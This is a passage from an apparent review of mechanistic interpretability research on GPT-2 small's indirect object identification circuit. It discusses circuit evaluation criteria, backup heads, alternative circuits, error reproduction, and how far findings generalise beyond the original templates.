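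Completeness requires the circuit C and the full model M to perform similarly when the same heads K are removed from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K inside the circuit. The two-route model shows why this is needed, since removing the whole published route leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still answers correctly through the other route. The 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The reference circuit therefore fails this criterion.

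Minimality requires that for every head v in the circuit, there is some K for which removing v from C∖K noticeably changes F. Every head passed, but for some heads F changed by only about 1% of the original logit difference. An effect that small is weak grounds for counting a method wrong when it leaves the head out.

Faithfulness was also the easiest criterion to meet. A smaller circuit without the Backup or Negative Name Movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. Removing heads at random or one class at a time showed that this smaller circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both it and the published circuit. Faithfulness alone would therefore give no reason to prefer the published circuit.

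### Heads that matter only after damage

The backup heads are the best understood source of incompleteness. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They gave the label "backup" to the eight heads that then had the largest direct effect on the answer. Four behave much like Name Movers, two copy both names equally, and two favour the subject.

A method that tests heads one at a time in the intact model tends to miss backup heads, because removing a dormant backup changes almost nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures each head's effect twice, with the Name Movers present and with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This recovered the eight labelled backups with an AUC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads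 instead did similar damage but gave an AUC of only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed. Adding the highest-ranked heads to a circuit without backups cut its incompleteness, on the paper's own measure, from 0.47 to 0.24.

A measure close to the one originally used to label the backups scored even higher, at 0.971. A method's score against the key therefore depends partly on how closely the method resembles the procedure that produced the key.

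### Two circuits for one task

A more basic objection is that there may be no single correct circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for one circuit in GPT-2 small and then for a second, with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the indirect object above the subject on every test prompt. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, or 4.1% of their union. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. A method that found one circuit could therefore get a poor overlap score if the other were the answer key.

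It is less clear that the model normally uses both circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept every other edge, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although all but 96 of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Either those 96 edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is removed. Accuracy is also a lenient measure here, since a tiny preference for the right name counts as much as the model's usual large one.

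Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of only three edges, and could still find other good circuits after ruling out any one of the three. A chain of three edges passes through at most two components, but the reference circuit's main route needs three heads in a row (Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover), so the three-edge circuit must reach its answers another way. This suggests that a circuit can do the task on these prompts without working the way the full model does, which is a problem for grading by faithfulness as well as by overlap.

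### Reproducing the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small prefers the subject's name on just under 1% of prompts. An explanation of how the model chooses a name should account for these errors too, but they are so rare that they barely affect an average score. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored them separately. The model made 225 errors on the held-out set of 26,000 prompts, and the reference circuit reproduced 32 of them, or 14.22%. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit chose the correct one on the other 193.

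They then searched for heads to add at specific token positions. An extended circuit with 63 more head-position pairs reproduced 169 errors (75.11%), but its agreement with the model on correctly answered prompts fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Over all 26,000 prompts, agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%, so an overall average would have hidden nearly all of the improvement on errors. Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, and a simple bias towards the subject's name reproduced 20%.

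Much of the information missing from the reference circuit is about the object. Mean ablation averages over all the objects in a template, so the heads outside the circuit can no longer convey which one appeared. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, the right answer returned when the researchers replaced the added heads' information about the object with information from a prompt where the object was "snack". This supports the original team's suspicion that the object matters.

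Circuits found by automatic methods also failed to reproduce most of the model's errors. In a separate test with mean ablation, the reference circuit reproduced 15.2% of errors, an ACDC circuit 11.8%, and a circuit from a method that learns which edges to prune 11.4%. A much larger circuit of 6,498 edges, found by attribution patching with integrated gradients, reproduced 41.7%. Giving errors half the total weight during an ACDC search raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. This would have been hard to detect with MIB's IOI prompts, because all four models rank the right name above the wrong one almost every time.

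### The case for keeping it

These results are a good reason to stop treating the 26 heads as the complete and only answer, but a weaker reason to abandon the dataset, because most of the results depended on it. Gong and colleagues could test whether their method finds dormant heads only because earlier work had labelled some. Zhang and colleagues could trace an error from the object to the S-Inhibition Heads and on to the Name Movers because they already knew roughly what those heads do. On a new task, they could have measured a missed error but not explained it.

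Some parts of the key also have better support than others. For the Name Movers, Wang and colleagues checked what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. This evidence does not depend on the ABC baseline or on any ablation. A method that misses all three Name Movers is probably wrong, but missing a head worth 1% of the logit difference may not be an error. Reporting which classes of head a method finds would therefore be more informative than reporting a single AUC. Faithfulness and agreement on errors could be reported too.

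The more serious risk is that researchers tune their methods to a shared test. Mueller and colleagues paired IOI and arithmetic with two tasks that interpretability researchers had barely studied for this reason. They also included a small transformer with a known circuit, so its answer key is correct by construction. But this model has 24 heads and was trained to implement its circuit, so testing a method on it can't show whether the method can handle the backup heads, opposing heads and stray influences in a model that nobody designed to be understood.

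## How far results carry beyond the fifteen templates

Researchers who say that the IOI findings generalise can mean that the model still picks the right name on new prompts, that the same heads still produce the answer, or, most strongly, that the algorithm Wang and colleagues gave for the circuit (list the names, remove any that repeat, output the one left) still describes what the model does. A model could answer every new prompt correctly with different heads. Even if it used the same heads, they could follow a rule that matches the stated algorithm only when exactly one name repeats.

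Researchers can show that the model still picks the right name by scoring it on the new prompts with the same scoring rule. To show that the same heads produce the answer, they need to intervene on those heads on the new prompts, because a head can still attend to the same words without affecting the answer. Testing the algorithm requires prompts on which it gives a different answer from other plausible rules, and the fifteen templates contain none. For example, Wang and colleagues describe the rule in their introduction as choosing the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, which gives the same answer on every template as dropping the repeated name.

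### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues separated the two rules by inserting a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary was tired", before John gives Mary the drink. Both names then occur twice, so dropping every repeated name leaves no name to output, while the rule about the last clause still gives "Mary". In a control set, the inserted sentence was about John, so his name appeared three times and Mary's once.

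| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of the indirect object | Model prefers the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone does not make the model less accurate. Neither rule fits the last row, though. If repetition alone decided the answer, the two names would be equally likely and the model would be wrong about half the time. If only the subject of the last clause mattered, a second "Mary" should have made little difference. Repetition evidently makes the model less likely to choose a name, but something else also favours the indirect object. The team noticed that the S-Inhibition Heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as to S2. They had not analysed this pattern because it never occurs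 in IOI or ABC prompts. They also conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

A later, informal experiment repeated a name inside a place name, comparing prompts in which John and Mary go to "Mary Park" with otherwise identical ones in which they go to "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs, the logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average, about a tenth of the drop in the table above, and the share of correct answers fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. From the second "Mary", the Duplicate Token Heads put 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention on the first, but the S-Inhibition Heads still attended mostly to S2. So the model can detect a repeated name without suppressing it much. Perhaps a second mention matters more when the person is the subject of a clause, as John is. The experiment recorded attention but did not intervene on any head, so it doesn't show what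 made the difference.

### A circuit that outperforms the full model

If the published circuit works as described, it should fail when both names repeat. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on two variants of the original templates, using 200 prompts for each. DoubleIO prompts add a clause such as "Mary was happy", and TripleIO prompts mention Mary once more after that. The table gives mean logit differences. The last column is for larger circuits they built afterwards.

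| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Published circuit ÷ model | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | n/a |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.974 |

The model got worse with each extra "Mary", but the circuit stayed near its original score. Nainani and colleagues report that the model prefers the right name about 89% of the time on DoubleIO prompts. They probably converted this figure from the average logit difference, since 2.118 corresponds to odds of 8.3 to 1, or 89%. The 89% isn't comparable with the 76.6% of prompts that the model got right in the original team's test.

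Their explanation, which they call S2 Hacking, is that the circuit succeeds because experimenters who run it on its own keep some heads active only at certain positions. The published circuit includes the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads only at S2, the second "John", so experimenters replace their output at the second "Mary" with an average. The circuit can therefore detect that John's name repeats but not that Mary's does. The S-Inhibition Heads then steer the Name Movers away from John, which leaves Mary as the only candidate.

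Attention patterns support this account. S-Inhibition Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but gives "John" more than twice as much in the isolated circuit. Duplicate Token Head 3.0 and Induction Heads 5.5 and 5.9 shift in the same direction. S-Inhibition Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend much more to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to choose correctly.

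Nainani and colleagues repeated the original path patching on the new prompts to find out how the full model handles them. The same Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads had the largest effects, and no new head had an effect close to theirs. The earlier heads in the circuit also mattered, but they now acted at the second "Mary" too, where they pushed the answer towards "John". They added 10 connections to the circuit for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. The extended circuits use the same 26 heads as the original.

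This is good evidence that the model reuses its heads. The reported overlap in connections, 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO, adds little because the team started from the published circuit's 110 connections and only added more (110/120 and 110/130). Extending the circuit shrinks the gap between circuit and model from 1.95 to 0.25 on TripleIO, but only from 0.60 to 0.50 on DoubleIO, where the circuit goes from too strong to too weak. The team ran no control with an extra mention of John, and several TripleIO templates mention the object an extra time, so part of the model's decline may not come from repeating "Mary".

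The algorithm drops repeated names regardless of their order, so it does not explain why the model's logit difference on DoubleIO prompts was 2.83 when Mary's name came first and 1.20 when John's did. Nainani and colleagues suggest that Previous Token Head 2.2 is responsible. It gave an average attention score of about 0.57 to whichever name came first and about 0.27 to the other. They left to later work a fuller test of how the model chooses between two repeated names.

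### Failures inside the template set

GPT-2 small also does poorly on some ordinary IOI prompts. The exhaustive search of BABA sentences found that it prefers the subject's name in 1.348% of them, or about 125,000 out of nine million. When Lisa is the giver and Katie the recipient, the mean logit difference is 0.018 with a standard deviation of 1.19, so the model is close to chance. The mean is below 0.3 when the recipient is Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay, compared with about 1.8 across all sentences where Lisa is the giver. GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large fail on only 0.044% and 0.064% of the same BABA sentences, so these names aren't inherently difficult.

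The failure rate for BABA prompts is about twice the 0.7% Wang and colleagues report for their sample. If that sample was split evenly between the two name orders, almost all of its failures must have been BABA prompts. That would fit the DoubleIO results, where the model also did better when the indirect object came first. It would also mean that the overall failure rate understates how often the model fails on BABA prompts.

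### Why an audit found 79.7% accuracy

The discrepancy is much larger in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), which reports that GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of 300 IOI prompts correctly and describes this as within the range Wang and colleagues reported. Wang and colleagues' figure is 99.3%, but the two percentages measure different things.

The original figure compares only the two names, so another word can rank above both. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi had the model generate its most likely continuation and required the first word to be exactly the indirect object's name. Under this much stricter rule, a model that continues with "the" fails even if it gives "Mary" a much higher probability than "John".

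The audit's prompts also differ from the original ones. They use 29 names, eight places, eight objects and four sentence forms. Most of the failures involve one object, "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives the keys (93.3%), but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The audit credits its objects to the original lists, but "the keys" can't have come from the original templates, because every template with an object slot puts "a" before the object.

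Another noun phrase often follows "the keys to", as in "the keys to the car", so the model may be predicting "the". Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that the word "keys" interferes with the choice of name. Their scoring rule can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing the two names' logits on the same 300 prompts would.

The audit's main purpose was to find internal signs of failure. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's internal state as thousands of features, most of them inactive at any one time. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys". Switching it off lowered accuracy on the keys prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature probably responds to the word without causing the failures. Across five random samples of prompts, the failure rate with keys stayed between 75% and 93.3%, but this feature had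 the strongest association with failure in only one sample. Overall accuracy ranged from 79.7%, the headline figure, to 85.7%.

### Different circuits for different prompts

The circuits discussed so far each summarise many prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, starts with a head that attends from one word to another. It splits the model's internal state at those words into contributions from earlier components, then removes the most influential ones until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention. ACC++ then repeats the process for the heads that sent them. It needs only one run of the model per prompt and no ABC baseline.

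One study compared circuits across both name orders and fifteen wordings, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups by name order, ABBA and BABA, with no clear pattern by wording within each group. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by wording instead. Results from a single template may therefore be fairly representative of one name order in GPT-2 small, but relying on one template would be riskier in Pythia.

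Many of GPT-2 small's heads received similar signals in both groups, but Name Mover Head 9.9 received very different ones. Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe the signals. In a BABA example, four heads mark the indirect object as the "second item in a parallel pair", and S-Inhibition Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the end of the prompt, which makes 9.9 attend to that name. In an ABBA example, the indirect object comes first, so that label can't identify it. The descriptions for that example are vaguer and refer to parallel or repeated structure.

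These descriptions are only suggestive. For GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that fitted the signal's strongest examples significantly better than random text. But the result agrees with the earlier swapping experiments, in which the position of the repeated name mattered more than its identity. It also shows how the same head can do the same job in different ways. The rule "drop the repeated name" gives the right output for both orders, but it leaves out how the model picks out the remaining name.

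The same pattern appeared in mGPT, a multilingual model, on IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The model reused components across languages, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language.

### New sentence frames and other models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found more in common between prompts by looking for directions in the model's internal state instead of individual heads. He used pairs of prompts that differ only in which of two names repeats. From 165 sentence frames, he extracted a small set of directions at S2 and another at END. He tested them on 27 new frames with 40 new names, and on the original fifteen templates.

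For GPT-2 small, the two sets contain 14 and 2 directions, out of 768 at each position. In the scores below, 1 means the model reliably distinguishes which name is correct, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it consistently reverses the answer.

| Intervention on GPT-2 small | New frames and names | Original templates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only these directions | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Remove them at both positions | 0.608 | 0.547 |
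| Reverse them at S2 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Reverse them at END | 0.064 | 0.037 |

The results were similar in five larger models, including one with 32 billion parameters. The information that decides the answer therefore seems to take a similar form across many wordings, even if different signals produce it. Removing the directions had less effect on new frames, which suggests that some of the information takes other routes there. Schiffman did not trace the directions back to heads, so the experiment can't show whether the 26 published heads produce them. Every frame repeats exactly one name, so the results don't extend to prompts like DoubleIO.

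Changing the wording of the prompts can still greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. Its IOI accuracy fell from 98% to 83% with names from another language and to 71% with rephrased templates. The researchers chose these changes because they caused a notable drop, so the figures don't show how the model does on a typical rephrasing.

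They mainly asked whether a known mechanism can predict which answers will be wrong. For IOI, the mechanism includes an internal variable for whether the answer is the first or the second name. Using ordinary prompts, they located the directions that carry this variable. To check a new prompt, they copied the variable's value from that prompt into several prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model then named the person in the expected position, they predicted a correct answer on the new prompt.

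With names from another language, this method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 99.7% of the time, while the model's own confidence did so 76.7% of the time. So the mechanism did not carry over to every new prompt, but checking for it showed where the mechanism had failed. This is more direct evidence about the algorithm than average accuracy, although it concerns one variable in Llama and not the heads in GPT-2 small.

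### The case for narrow templates

The narrow set of prompts made many of these findings possible, though an obvious response to them is to use more varied prompts, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does with its 43 templates. Wang and colleagues could attribute the 23.4% error rate to a second "Mary" because they controlled every token and could put "John" in the same place. The effect of "the keys" stood out because the audit's prompts were otherwise so alike. In ordinary text, the object, the names, their order and the distance between them would all vary together, so such effects would be harder to isolate.

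Shared prompts also make studies comparable. Because Nainani and colleagues knew how the circuit's 26 heads behaved on the original prompts, they could tell that its performance on DoubleIO was suspicious. If every study used its own sentences, a difference between two circuits could come from either the prompts or the method. The 79.7% figure shows how easily this happens even when two studies describe their task the same way.

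Wang and colleagues compare their work to the use of model organisms in biology, where close study of one species leads to discoveries about others. Their own data offer some support for this. They ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence followed by an exact copy. Duplicate Token Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence, and Previous Token Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the token just before. These heads therefore behave similarly on text with no names or grammar. Head 0.10, a weaker member of the duplicate-token class, did not show up in this test.

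Anyone who uses the analogy also has to check whether a finding holds elsewhere, as biologists do when they move from one species to another. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues found that only some of the heads that directly affect the answer attend to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism than in GPT-2 small. The most useful check of a claim about the algorithm is often a small change to the original templates, such as a second mention of the indirect object with a matching control. Thousands more sentences that each repeat one name would test much more thoroughly whether a result depends on wording, but they couldn't show whether the model drops the repeated name or avoids the subject of the last clause.
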